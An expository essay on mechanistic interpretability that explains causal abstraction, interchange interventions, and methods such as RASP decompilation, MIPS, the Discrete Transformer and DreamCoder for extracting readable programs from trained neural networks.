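# Learned libraries and language-model programs as vocabularies for extracting algorithms from neural networks

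## Programs as statements of what a network computes

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability studies the inside of trained networks to work out how they arrive at their outputs. Its results can take the form of a program, short enough for a person to read, that describes the algorithm the network carries out. Mechanism extraction means recovering such a program from a trained network.

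As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, a network's weights and activations already account for everything it does, but in too much detail for anyone to understand. Writing a clear algorithm for a task the network performs isn't hard, but showing that the network uses that algorithm is. A program is useful here because it avoids the ambiguity an English description can have, and because it can run in place of the part of the network it describes. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) make this replacement to test whether the description is right.

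### The parts of a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. For example, in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) further trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers. A typical input was "4+5+6=", which is six tokens long.

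For each token the network keeps a vector of 768 numbers. This vector, as it passes from layer to layer, is the residual stream at that token's position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the stream as a shared channel: every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer makes two additions (leaving aside some rescaling):

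h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream at any depth equals the vectors for the input tokens plus everything the components have added so far. This additive structure lets researchers trace a result back to particular components. *Tracr* (2023) compares the stream to a memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head computes three vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. The closer the match between the query at one position and the key at another, the more of the second position's value the head adds to the stream at the first. These weights form the attention matrix, with a row and a column for every token:

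A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here Q and K hold the queries and keys, d is the length of each query and key, and the softmax function makes every row sum to one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each layer. In this model, as in most language models that generate text, a position cannot access later tokens. For example, the network can combine 4 with 5 at the "5" in "4+5+6=", but it cannot yet use the 6.

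The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers apply the same computation to each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the different roles of attention heads and MLP layers with the Golden Gate Bridge. An attention head brings the information for "Golden Gate" and for "Bridge" to the same position, and the MLP layer there combines the two into a representation of the bridge.

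A network could plausibly use these parts to complete "4+5+6=" as follows. A head carries the 4 to the position of the 5, an MLP layer adds them, later heads carry that sum and the 6 to the equals sign, and another MLP layer adds those. This explanation fits the architecture and gives the right answer, but the network may not actually work this way.

### When a network implements a program

Different programs can produce the same outputs, so correct outputs cannot show which program a network implements. For example, (x + y) + z, x + (y + z) and a table of all the answers agree on every input but differ in the intermediate values they compute. A claim that a network implements one of them is therefore a claim about the network's intermediate values, and the definition of "implements" must refer to those values.

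Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, supply one by treating both the network and the program as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. In the network the variables are activations. In (x + y) + z they are the three inputs, the intermediate sum s = x + y, and the output s + z. An intervention fixes a variable at some chosen value and lets everything that depends on it recompute. Causal abstraction is the relation in which interventions on the program's variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. Write τ for the map that translates states of the network into states of the program, and ω for the map that translates interventions. The condition is

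τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(P_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i, where Nᵢ is the network under that intervention and P_ω(i) is the program under the translated one. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the program. Both routes must end in the same state.

A small hand-built network from the same paper illustrates such a translation. The network takes four inputs and decides whether the first pair stand in the same relation (equal or different) as the second pair. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The program's variable "the first two inputs are the same" corresponds to this pair of neurons and is true exactly when both are zero. Neither neuron is enough alone. The translation is harder to find in networks that learn the task from data. In one of them, researchers found no grouping of neurons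 that worked. They found the variable only after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, along directions that each involved many neurons. Whether a network implements a program thus depends on which translations are allowed, and Geiger, Harding and Icard build that dependence into their definition. Early philosophical accounts required only some mapping between the states of a system and the states of a computation. Many philosophers came to see this as too weak because of a series of "triviality arguments". Even under stricter rules, the same network can count as implementing more than one program.

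Researchers mostly test the relation with interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with the value it takes on another input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that some location L inside the network holds x + y. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network returns 6. The experimenter runs it on (4, 5, 6), records the activation at L, then runs (1, 2, 3) again with the recorded activation in place of the original. If L holds x + y, the network should now add 9 and 3 and return 12. If nothing downstream uses L, it will still return 6.

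An answer of 12 would still not show that L holds x + y. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so a location that held y + z, or x + z, would give 12 as well. A swap from (4, 7, 9) separates all the possibilities:

| What L holds | Output on (1, 2, 3) after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output on (1, 2, 3) after a swap from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |
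| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 11 |
| z | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |

For this reason, the 2021 paper requires agreement on every pair of inputs. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. Checking them all is feasible for a toy task, but on larger tasks researchers sample pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the program's output after the matching swap. This score is one measure of faithfulness, which is how well an extracted program matches the network's computation, not just its outputs on ordinary inputs.

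Copying values from a second input has an advantage over setting them by hand because the component only receives values it would really take. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *MIB* and note that the popular name "activation patching" also covers cruder operations, such as setting a component to zero or adding noise. Probing, an older technique, trains a small model to predict some quantity from a network's activations. It gives weaker evidence because the small model can succeed at a location that plays no part in producing the output.

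Pîslar and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2 small, which they had trained until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They searched the residual stream after each layer for the separate numbers, the three pair sums and the total. They used distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) that learns the rotation under which the swaps work best. The stream held the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and only the total by layer 11. In between, x + y scored better than the other two pair sums, probably because at y's position the network has access to x but not to z, but its accuracy was only partial. Pîslar and colleagues infer that the network represents different quantities for different inputs at these layers, and they described it better by assigning some inputs to one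 program and some to another.

The hypothesis that the stream holds the total scored perfectly at every layer, including the early ones where no addition had yet taken place. It could hardly have failed, because its only intermediate variable equals the answer, so it amounts to the claim that the inputs affect the output through the stream. An accuracy score means little unless we know how much internal structure the program specifies. Even then, a partial score is hard to interpret on its own. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether 70 percent should count as a mostly correct account or could come from a completely misleading one.

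Some evidence suggests that finding internal variables is worth the extra work. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly on inputs unlike those used to study it. Their best method checked whether the model still computed the variables of a previously identified mechanism. It improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84 percent on a standard measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

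### Where the candidates come from

The test above requires a program to test. The 2021 procedure has three stages: formulate a hypothesis as a causal model, search for the places in the network that might correspond to its variables, and run the interchange interventions. Causal abstraction governs only the last two. In the paper's main experiment, the task was to judge the logical relation between two sentences. A known logic program had generated the correct labels, so Geiger and colleagues tested simplified versions of that program. They found that a network based on the language model BERT, with 88 percent accuracy on the task, had partly reproduced the program's structure, and that a simpler network with 46 percent accuracy had not. Few tasks come with such a program. Researchers typically propose one from what they already know of the task, according to Huang and colleagues, who also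 mention some recent attempts to automate this step.

Finding such a program automatically requires searching a space of possible programs. A primitive is an operation that a program can use without defining it, and counts of primitives also include inputs and constants. The vocabulary is the set of primitives and ready-made functions available to the search. A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small language designed for one kind of task, with primitives suited to it. Infinitely many programs solve any given task, since one can always add useless steps, so a search must try programs in some order. Searches commonly try the shortest or most probable programs first.

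The number of bits needed to write a program depends on the vocabulary. Suppose a network computes x + y + 4, and the vocabulary has eight primitives: the inputs x, y and z, the operations +, − and ×, and the constants 1 and 4. The program (x + y) + 4 has five nodes: two additions, x, y and 4. If all eight primitives are equally likely at each node, each node takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits and the program takes 15. There are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 bit strings of that length.

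If the list contained the constant 0 instead of 4, the search would have to build 4 as 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, which takes seven nodes. The program would grow from five nodes (15 bits) to 11 (33 bits), and about 262,000 times as many candidates (2¹⁸) would come before it. At a million candidates a second, a search that took a thirtieth of a second would take more than two hours. This overstates the increase because it includes strings that are not valid expressions, but counting only the valid ones of each length still gives a factor of about 71,000.

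Putting the 4 back as a ninth primitive adds few bits by comparison. Each node then takes log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits instead of 3, so the five-node program takes just under 16 bits, and there are fewer than twice as many candidates as with the original eight. But a vocabulary should not include everything that might help, because each addition increases the bits per node in every program, even those that don't use it. With 97 primitives, the five-node program takes 33 bits again, and the whole advantage of having the constant 4 is gone. The list has to be short and contain the right primitives, and someone or something has to know which those are.

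Search bias is the tendency of a vocabulary and a search procedure to reach some programs before others. It affects running time and also which program a researcher reports, if they stop at the first one that fits. For the network that adds x, y and z, a search with a primitive "sum" that accepts any number of inputs reaches sum(x, y, z) before (x + y) + z, because the first has four nodes and the second has five. The program sum(x, y, z) matches the network on every input but has no intermediate value for an interchange intervention to test. If the only addition in the vocabulary takes two arguments, the search returns a program that implies the network computes a specific intermediate sum. Whether that sum is x + y or y + z depends only on the order in which the search breaks ties.

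The vocabulary can come from three main sources. Researchers can fix it in advance, as with RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer's layers. A system can learn it, as DreamCoder does by finding structure that recurs in its solutions to earlier problems and adding it to the vocabulary as new functions. Or a language model can write candidate programs in a general-purpose language. Hayes and colleagues, for example, asked one for Python programs that reproduce the attention matrices of individual heads.

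## The case for a vocabulary fixed by researchers

Researchers design a neural network's architecture and know every operation it contains, so they can use it to choose the vocabulary's primitives. A transformer consists of little more than attention heads and MLP layers. A language with operations for only these two is small, and its programs describe computations a transformer could perform.

With a language this close to the architecture, researchers can translate the network's weights into the language and simplify the result, instead of guessing at programs and testing them. If the language can express every network of a certain type, but no short program matches one of them, that network probably doesn't use a simple algorithm. It is harder to conclude this when a language model writes candidates in Python and none of them fits, because the model may never have generated the right program.

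### A language modelled on the transformer

The best-known language of this kind is RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. The operation "select" compares positions in pairs and returns a table of true and false values, which serves as an attention matrix. "Aggregate" takes this table and a variable, and gives each position the average of the variable's values at the positions selected for it. Element-wise operations change the value at each position separately, as MLP layers do.

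In the word "hey", for example, select(indices, indices, <) marks the letters that come before each letter. Aggregating the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with this table gives 0 for the "h", which has no letters before it, 1 for the "e", and 1.5 for the "y", the average of 1 and 2. A program can reverse a string with only one select and one aggregate. Each position selects the position equally far from the other end and copies its token.

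RASP has led to two forerunners of program extraction. Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, and Transformer Programs, a method from 2023, constrains transformers during training so that they can be converted directly into code. Neither recovers a program from a transformer trained in the usual way.

### Reading an algorithm from a recurrent network

Researchers first automated the whole route from a trained network to a program on a simpler architecture. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, worked with recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which take in a sequence one element at a time and keep their memory in a vector called the hidden state. At step i the network computes

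hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

where x is the input, h the hidden state and y the output. The functions f and g are small MLPs and stay the same at every step. The outline of the program is therefore known in advance: it is a loop, and only f and g are missing. The method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), fills them in.

MIPS first searches for the smallest RNN that can do the task. It trains networks of increasing size until one gets every test example right, then tries smaller ones. For a task such as "return the number from k steps ago", the smallest network had a hidden state of k + 1 numbers, exactly enough to store the current number and the k before it.

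The weights of such a network still look random, because the coordinates of the hidden state are arbitrary. Rotating or stretching them leaves the outputs unchanged if the surrounding weights are adjusted to match. MIPS therefore looks for coordinates in which the weights are as simple as possible, and rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number. For example, when the task is to sum the last five numbers, the program extracted without this step starts its variables at values such as 198 and 483 and updates them with long formulas. After simplification, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

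MIPS next converts the hidden state, which is still a vector of real numbers, into integers or bits. When Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 hidden states from a network that adds binary numbers, the points fell into four tight clusters, which encoded two bits, the output digit and the carry. In other tasks the points lie on a grid. Suppose a one-dimensional hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, and the values equal 1.5n + 0.2 for n = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the network is storing those four integers.

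Once the states are discrete, f and g become lookup tables, and MIPS uses symbolic regression to search for the simplest formula that reproduces each table. For bits, it uses Boolean formulas. For integers, it tries a linear formula and then a brute-force search over ten operations, including addition, subtraction and multiplication. In the program for binary addition, c and d are the next two digits and b is the carry. The new output digit is b XOR c XOR d, and the new carry is 1 if b + c + d is greater than 1. This is the carrying method taught in school, and MIPS extracted it from the network's weights without any human-written code to imitate.

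MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where solving a task meant producing a Python program with 100 percent accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, solved 30 when Michaud and colleagues gave it ten input-output examples and three attempts per task. Only MIPS solved 13 of the tasks, and only GPT-4 Turbo solved another 11. The comparison is now old and limited to tasks that an RNN had learned perfectly. Still, MIPS's results show that ten operations and two data types were enough to extract working programs from about half of these networks.

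Some failures were near misses. In one task, the lookup table had the wrong integer in a few places, so no formula fitted it, although a person could still work out the rule from the table. Other failures came from the choice of data types. MIPS could not extract a program for reporting the most frequent number so far, and Michaud and colleagues attribute this to networks storing continuous quantities, when the vocabulary had only bits and integers.

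### Translating a transformer into D-RASP

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to ordinary transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. Their dialect of RASP, called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), can represent a transformer exactly. In D-RASP, select returns a numerical score for each pair of positions instead of true or false, and aggregate turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, as an attention head does. Every program starts with the variables "token", which records the token at each position, and "pos", which records the position. A final operation, "project", turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

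The translation relies on the residual stream being a sum. At the start, the stream at position i is E·tokenᵢ + P·posᵢ, where the matrices E and P turn tokens and positions into vectors. If W_Q and W_K are the matrices with which a head in the first layer computes its queries and keys, its score for positions i and j is (ignoring a constant factor)

(E·tokenᵢ + P·posᵢ)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K (E·tokenⱼ + P·posⱼ)

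Multiplying this out gives four terms, which pair token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one select operation with its own matrix. The token-with-token matrix is EᵀW_QᵀW_K E. It has a row and a column for every token in the alphabet, so a person can look up how strongly "a" attends to "b". The coordinates of the residual stream usually can't be read this way. The same expansion then applies to each layer in turn, up to the output.

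One step in a transformer gets in the way. Before each component takes its input, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the stream's vector and divides by its standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on all the terms of the sum together, so one can no longer treat the terms separately. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the division:

(x − x̄)γ / √(σ²(x) + ε) + β ⇒ (x − x̄)γ′ + β

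Here x̄ and σ²(x) are the mean and variance of the vector, γ and β are parameters of the network, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and γ′ is the new constant. Huang and colleagues prove that if the two sides are equal, a D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the network and can be written down from the weights. They have to test whether the two sides are close enough for each network.

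The exact program is usually far too long to read. In a network with four heads per layer, each head creates a new version of every existing variable, and a later step doubles the total by giving each variable its own MLP. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold per layer: 2, 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000. Each head needs a select for every pair of variables and an aggregate for every variable, so the heads in the fourth layer need 4 × (2,000² + 2,000), or about 16 million lines, nearly all of them selects. The full translation has 56 lines for a network with one such layer and 16,201,616 for a network with four.

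Most of those lines make no difference to the output, and causal pruning removes them. Huang and colleagues attach a trainable gate to each connection. A closed gate replaces what would pass through it with a constant, which cannot carry information about the input. Training balances two penalties, one for each open gate and one for any change in the network's predictions. Each connection between whole heads and MLPs stands for many lines, so they prune these connections first and expand only the ones that remain, which avoids writing out all 16 million lines.

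The remaining operations contain matrices and functions taken from the network, and the method tries to replace these with primitives from a library that the researchers wrote. For select and project, the library includes a matrix that matches identical tokens, one that matches the previous position, one that picks out a special marker such as the end of the sequence, and one that treats all positions alike. For MLPs, it includes a function that returns its input unchanged and one that keeps only the largest entry. A replacement stays if the program still matches the network closely enough.

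Huang and colleagues evaluate their programs by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. They count a decompilation as successful if match accuracy is at least 90 percent, and they report the shortest program that reaches that threshold. They call such a program "causally faithful", but match accuracy compares only outputs. The reason to think that the program also follows the network's internal steps is that it began as an exact translation of the network, from which they then cut connections. Pruning and replacement did little damage, and the finished programs averaged 95 percent match accuracy.

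### What D-RASP recovered

Huang and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect that transformers would decompile if they length-generalize, meaning that they stay accurate on inputs longer than any in training. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had proposed in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that transformers length-generalize on tasks with a short program in a variant of RASP. They wrote such programs for counting, finding the most frequent token and copying a string without repeated tokens. If their proposal is right, length-generalizing networks should contain short programs for a decompiler to find, and there is less reason to expect them in other networks.

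To test this, Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey some rule. For each language, the network had to predict which symbols could come next. For each task, they kept the network that generalized best.

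| Tasks | Did the best network length-generalize? | Number of tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The program for finding the most frequent character shows how much pruning can achieve. It has three lines (in slightly simplified notation), whether it comes from the 56-line translation or the one with 16,201,616 lines:

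```
a = aggregate(token)
logits = project(a)
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

The aggregate has no select, so it gives every position equal weight. The string "banana", with a marker at each end, has eight tokens. At the last position, the variable a holds 3/8 for "a", 2/8 for "n", and 1/8 each for "b" and the two markers. The project line uses these fractions as scores, and the highest score determines the output. Because the program compares proportions, it doesn't depend on the length of the string, which fits with the network's accuracy on strings three times as long as its training strings.

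The program for copying a string without repeats uses two rounds of attention, and all its operations come from the library. Given 14 23 6 9 and a separator, the network must write 14 23 6 9 again. In the first round, each position selects the position just before it and stores the token there, so the position of the 23 now also holds a 14. In the second, each position selects the position whose stored token matches its own token. When the network has just written 14, this selects the position of the 23, and the network writes 23. Another rule retrieves the first number after the separator, and a constant bias toward the end marker makes the network stop when no other token scores highly.

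Interpretability researchers already knew this two-step pattern as an "induction head", and Zhou and colleagues had predicted that transformers would use it for copying. The decompiler found it without being set up to look for it. The program also shows why repeats cause trouble. If the string contained two 23s, a 23 would select two positions and the program could not determine which number comes next. Copying with repeats was one of the three algorithmic tasks on which no network generalized.

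Another advantage of a fixed language is that people can prove things about it. Huang and colleagues show that a restricted part of D-RASP can express exactly the same functions as C-RASP, an older dialect whose limits theorists have studied. They can therefore show, before training any network, that no program in this restricted part can perform certain tasks. It would be hard to show anything similar for a vocabulary that changes during the search.

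### Training a network so that it can be read

Unlike D-RASP, which takes the network as it is, *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) changes the network so that it matches the vocabulary by the end of training. In its Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of single numbers. Each component appends its output to the list rather than adding it to the existing numbers, so outputs from different components never mix.

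Each component also learns which entries of the list to use. Early in training, each of its inputs is a weighted blend of many entries. As a setting called the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, the weights concentrate until each input comes from a single entry. The attention heads go through the same process and end up copying one number from one position. All arithmetic happens in tiny MLPs, which normally take two numbers and return one, and in a final weighted sum.

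Zhang and colleagues then test whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance, such as one step back, or copies the largest or smallest of the last few values. A head counts as a match if its attention follows one of these patterns often enough on a set of test inputs. For each MLP, they record the inputs and outputs and run PySR, a symbolic regression program that evolves formulas by mutation and selection. They then work backwards from the output, replacing each component with its pattern or formula until only the original inputs remain.

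One of the tasks is to report whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted program has a head that copies the previous bit and an MLP that multiplies the two bits after some shifting and scaling. Simplified, it reads

yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁

which is 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. A Boolean vocabulary would have expressed the same function as XOR. PySR had arithmetic to work with, so it returned arithmetic.

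The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with integer answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. The clearest failures were a physics simulation with a magnetic field (2 percent accuracy) and binary division by 3 (67 percent). The Discrete Transformer also produced close matches on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average, to which MIPS does not apply.

These programs come from networks with one or two layers, on sequences of ten numbers, and Zhang and colleagues present the architecture as a testbed. We can't infer from them which algorithm an ordinary transformer would have learned, because the constraints affect what the network learns. For example, when the task is to return the larger of two numbers, the network normally computes the answer in an MLP. After Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, it learned to pick out the larger number with attention.

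### Where the vocabulary runs out

Even successful decompilations often contain parts that no library primitive matches. In the finished D-RASP programs, primitives replaced 34 percent of the select operations, 30 percent of the project operations and 19 percent of the MLP operations. The rest are matrices and functions from the network. Their entries are pushed towards zero and whole numbers where possible, but people still have to work out what they do.

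In the sorting task, for example, the network receives 10 15 4 9 and must write 4 9 10 15. A select operation in the sorting program uses a matrix to score each number against the current one, and numbers slightly larger than the current one score highest. At the 4, it favours the 9 over the 10 and the 15. The library has no primitive for "the next larger number", so the program keeps the raw matrix, which has more than 22,000 entries because there are 150 possible numbers. Huang and colleagues found this pattern by looking at a heat map of the matrix.

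The MLP that follows has no name in the library either. Huang and colleagues fed it 12 sample inputs and looked at the outputs. The MLP sharpens the result of the attention step so that a single number stands out, and when no larger number exists and the attention is spread evenly, it produces the end marker. The library has a function that keeps only the largest entry, but it failed to match here, perhaps because the MLP also has to recognize when to stop. The explanation is convincing, but it is the kind of English description, based on a dozen examples, that a program was supposed to make unnecessary.

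The Discrete Transformer has a similar problem with attention heads that fit neither of the two patterns. Zhang and colleagues traced where the outputs of such heads went and found that, in the network for bitwise AND, no later component used the output of a head with a disordered attention matrix, so they could ignore it. They report that unmatched heads were harmless noise across the benchmark. That is good evidence for these tasks, but the sample was not neutral, because they left out tasks whose rules PySR's standard operators cannot express, such as recognizing a palindrome.

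The vocabulary also includes the number of inputs to an operation. When Zhang and colleagues limited each MLP to two inputs, a small network failed to learn the parity of the last three bits. Its typical error was 0.47, hardly better than always answering one half. With three inputs per MLP, the error fell to about three millionths.

### Two readings of a failed decompilation

Huang and colleagues treat the failure to decompile some networks as a finding about transformers rather than a defect of the method. They think such a network probably relies on heuristics that work at the lengths it was trained on, and has no short program to extract. They argue that we should not expect to decompile networks that fail to length-generalize.

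Several of their results fit this account. None of the six tasks without length generalization yielded a program. They also tried to decompile a copying network at several points during its training. Decompilation failed when the network was 99.4 percent accurate on short strings but only 50.8 percent accurate on the longest, and succeeded once the network was fully trained. They then restored ordinary layer normalization to the networks they had failed to decompile and pruned them again. Most still needed a large share of their connections, so the simplified normalization was not the only obstacle.

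The other interpretation is that the networks had learned simple algorithms that the language used for decompilation could not express. The main evidence is five formal languages whose networks length-generalized but did not decompile. All five networks were 100 percent accurate at every length tested. One had learned to recognize strings without three zeros in a row, a rule that can be stated in half a line. Decompilation failed in all five cases because no constant could replace the division in layer normalization.

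One of the five concerns brackets nested at most three deep. The networks for depths of two, four and 12 did decompile, and they all use versions of the same algorithm, which computes the proportions of opening and closing brackets so far and allows a closing bracket only when there are more opening ones. The network for depth three probably has a comparable algorithm but uses layer normalization for part of the computation. D-RASP could in principle treat the normalization as one more element-wise function, but the result would be a vector in the network's own coordinates, which nobody can read.

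Another of the five languages better supports Huang and colleagues' view. In that language, the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0, so a network has to keep track of the most recent 0 or 1 while ignoring any number of 2s. Theorists had already shown that C-RASP cannot express this language, so the limitation could be known beforehand. Huang and colleagues suspect that the network scored perfectly because the test set was easy.

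Generalization is also a less reliable predictor of decompilation across repeated training runs. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. On copying strings in which no two neighbouring tokens repeat as a pair, all ten generalized but only seven decompiled. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none of the ten generalized, yet two decompiled. Some failures to decompile depended on the range of input lengths. Of six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones, three decompiled once the program had to match them only up to length 50. A simple program described what those three did on short inputs, and they had originally failed to decompile because they behaved erratically on long ones.

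Some failures of the other two methods were clearly due to their vocabularies. MIPS could not express the most frequent number so far, while D-RASP, which has averaging built in, can express the most frequent character in three lines. This is not a controlled comparison, because the networks differ. Zhang and colleagues came closer to one with two tasks that their original two attention patterns did not cover: looking up a value by its key and averaging all the values so far. After they added a pattern for each task, their method extracted accurate programs for both.

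A failed decompilation therefore shows only that the method found no short program in this language that matched the network on 90 percent of the inputs tested. How strongly it suggests that the network has no simple algorithm depends on how likely the language is to have every operation needed. The best way to find out whether one is missing is to add an operation and try again. Zhang and colleagues could do that because they had chosen the tasks and knew that one of them required an average.

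## The case for learning the vocabulary by compression: DreamCoder and Stitch

Huang and colleagues had to look at a heat map to discover that their D-RASP library lacked a primitive for "the next larger number". Library learning replaces such guesswork with a rule. A system looks for recurring structure in programs that already solve some tasks, and adds a piece of it to the vocabulary as a library function if this makes the programs shorter overall.

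On this view, a primitive belongs in the vocabulary if it shortens many programs, however natural or unnatural it seems to a researcher. A primitive that no solution uses only slows the search, but one that shortens twenty solutions will speed up the search for the next solution with the same structure. Total program length accounts for both effects. Researchers who disagree about a vocabulary can write the same programs in both versions and compare the lengths.

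### What a library function saves

Suppose a system's base language, the primitives it starts from, contains x, y, + and ×, and several programs compute (x × x) + (y × y). This expression has seven nodes, and a library function for it replaces them with one. If the programs use the function four times, they shrink by 4 × 6 = 24 nodes in total. The definition adds seven nodes to the library, so the net saving is 17 nodes. If the function were used only once, it would save six nodes, one fewer than its definition adds.

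In general, a function with a body of b nodes, used n times through calls of c nodes each, saves

n(b − c) − b

nodes. Arguments make the calls longer. A more flexible version, f(α, β) = (α × α) + (β × β), works for any two numbers, but a call such as f(x, 4) takes three nodes. Four uses then gain only 4 × 4 − 7 = 9.

A single use can reduce the total size only if the definition repeats an argument. If α stands for a ten-node expression, the original program contains that expression twice and the call contains it once. With a single node for β, the program shrinks from 25 nodes to 12, which saves more nodes than the definition adds.

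### How DreamCoder learns a library

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) combines this rule with a program search that uses the library as it grows. The system takes a base language and typically 100 to 200 tasks. Most tasks consist of a few input-output examples, such as [1 2 3] → [2 4 6]. DreamCoder then cycles through three phases, called wake, abstraction and dreaming.

In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve the tasks. For a task x, the best program ρ is the one with the highest value of

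P(x | ρ) · P(ρ | L)

where L is the current library, including the base language. For tasks with input-output examples, the first factor is 1 if the program reproduces the examples and 0 if it does not. The second factor is the program's probability before anyone has looked at the examples, and it favours short programs. A program that takes 15 bits to write, for instance, has a probability of 2⁻¹⁵. DreamCoder learns a weight for each function, so common functions take fewer bits than rare ones. It tries candidates from the most to the least probable until time runs out, and keeps up to five solutions per task.

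In the abstraction phase, the solutions stay fixed and DreamCoder looks for the library that maximizes

P(L) · ∏ₓ max P(x | ρ′) · P(ρ′ | L)

The product runs over the solved tasks, and the maximum runs over all refactorings ρ′ of the solution to x. A refactoring is another way of writing the same program. P(L) falls exponentially with the total size of the functions in the library. After taking logarithms, maximizing this product is the same as minimizing

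length of L + Σₓ length of the shortest refactoring of x's solution

which is the calculation from the worked example, in bits instead of nodes. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, by Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), also titled *DreamCoder*, adds a fixed charge for each function in the vocabulary. DreamCoder keeps adding functions until no further one improves the total.

Refactoring is necessary because programs can share structure that is hard to see in their original form. Ellis and colleagues illustrate this with two programs, one that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number. In simplified notation, they are:

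```
double(l)    = if empty(l) then []
               else (first(l) + first(l)) followed by double(rest(l))

decrement(l) = if empty(l) then []
               else (first(l) - 1) followed by decrement(rest(l))
```

The programs differ in the expression that computes each new element. DreamCoder can rewrite both expressions as f(first(l)), where f(z) is z + z in one program and z − 1 in the other. The rest of the code is then identical, and it becomes a library function, known to programmers as "map", that applies any given f to every element of a list.

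Each of these two programs has about 10¹⁴ possible refactorings, so DreamCoder stores them together, with their common parts shared, instead of listing them one by one. In the expression 5 + 5, for example, moving the number 5 out into an argument x gives four versions, because each 5 can either stay or become an x. DreamCoder stores all four as a single sum with the choice "5 or x" in both places. With 20 such places, 20 choices would represent 2²⁰ programs, or about a million. For the map example, a graph with a million nodes represents all 10¹⁴ refactorings, and DreamCoder can compute it in minutes. It also limits how many steps a refactoring can be from the original, normally to three. Each step moves one piece of the program out into an argument.

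In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder trains a neural network to predict from a task's examples which functions the solution will use. This recognition network only guides the search and is not studied itself. About a hundred tasks are too few to train it, so half the training data comes from random programs. DreamCoder assembles these from the library, runs them to produce new tasks, and searches for the most probable solution to each. The random programs become more useful for training as the library improves. Solutions written with library functions have fewer nodes, and the recognition network narrows the options worth trying at each one.

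The recognition network also learns to favour one way of writing a program over equivalent ones. Ellis and colleagues tested this on sums of zeros and ones. Additions of zero fell from 37.4 percent with a simpler training method to 2.5 percent, and grouping to the right, as in 1 + (1 + 1), rose from 63 percent to 97.9 percent. With other random seeds, the network learned to group to the left. Favouring one form saves time when any correct program will do. It could mislead in mechanism extraction, because the search would favour (x + y) + z over x + (y + z), or the reverse, for reasons unrelated to the network being studied.

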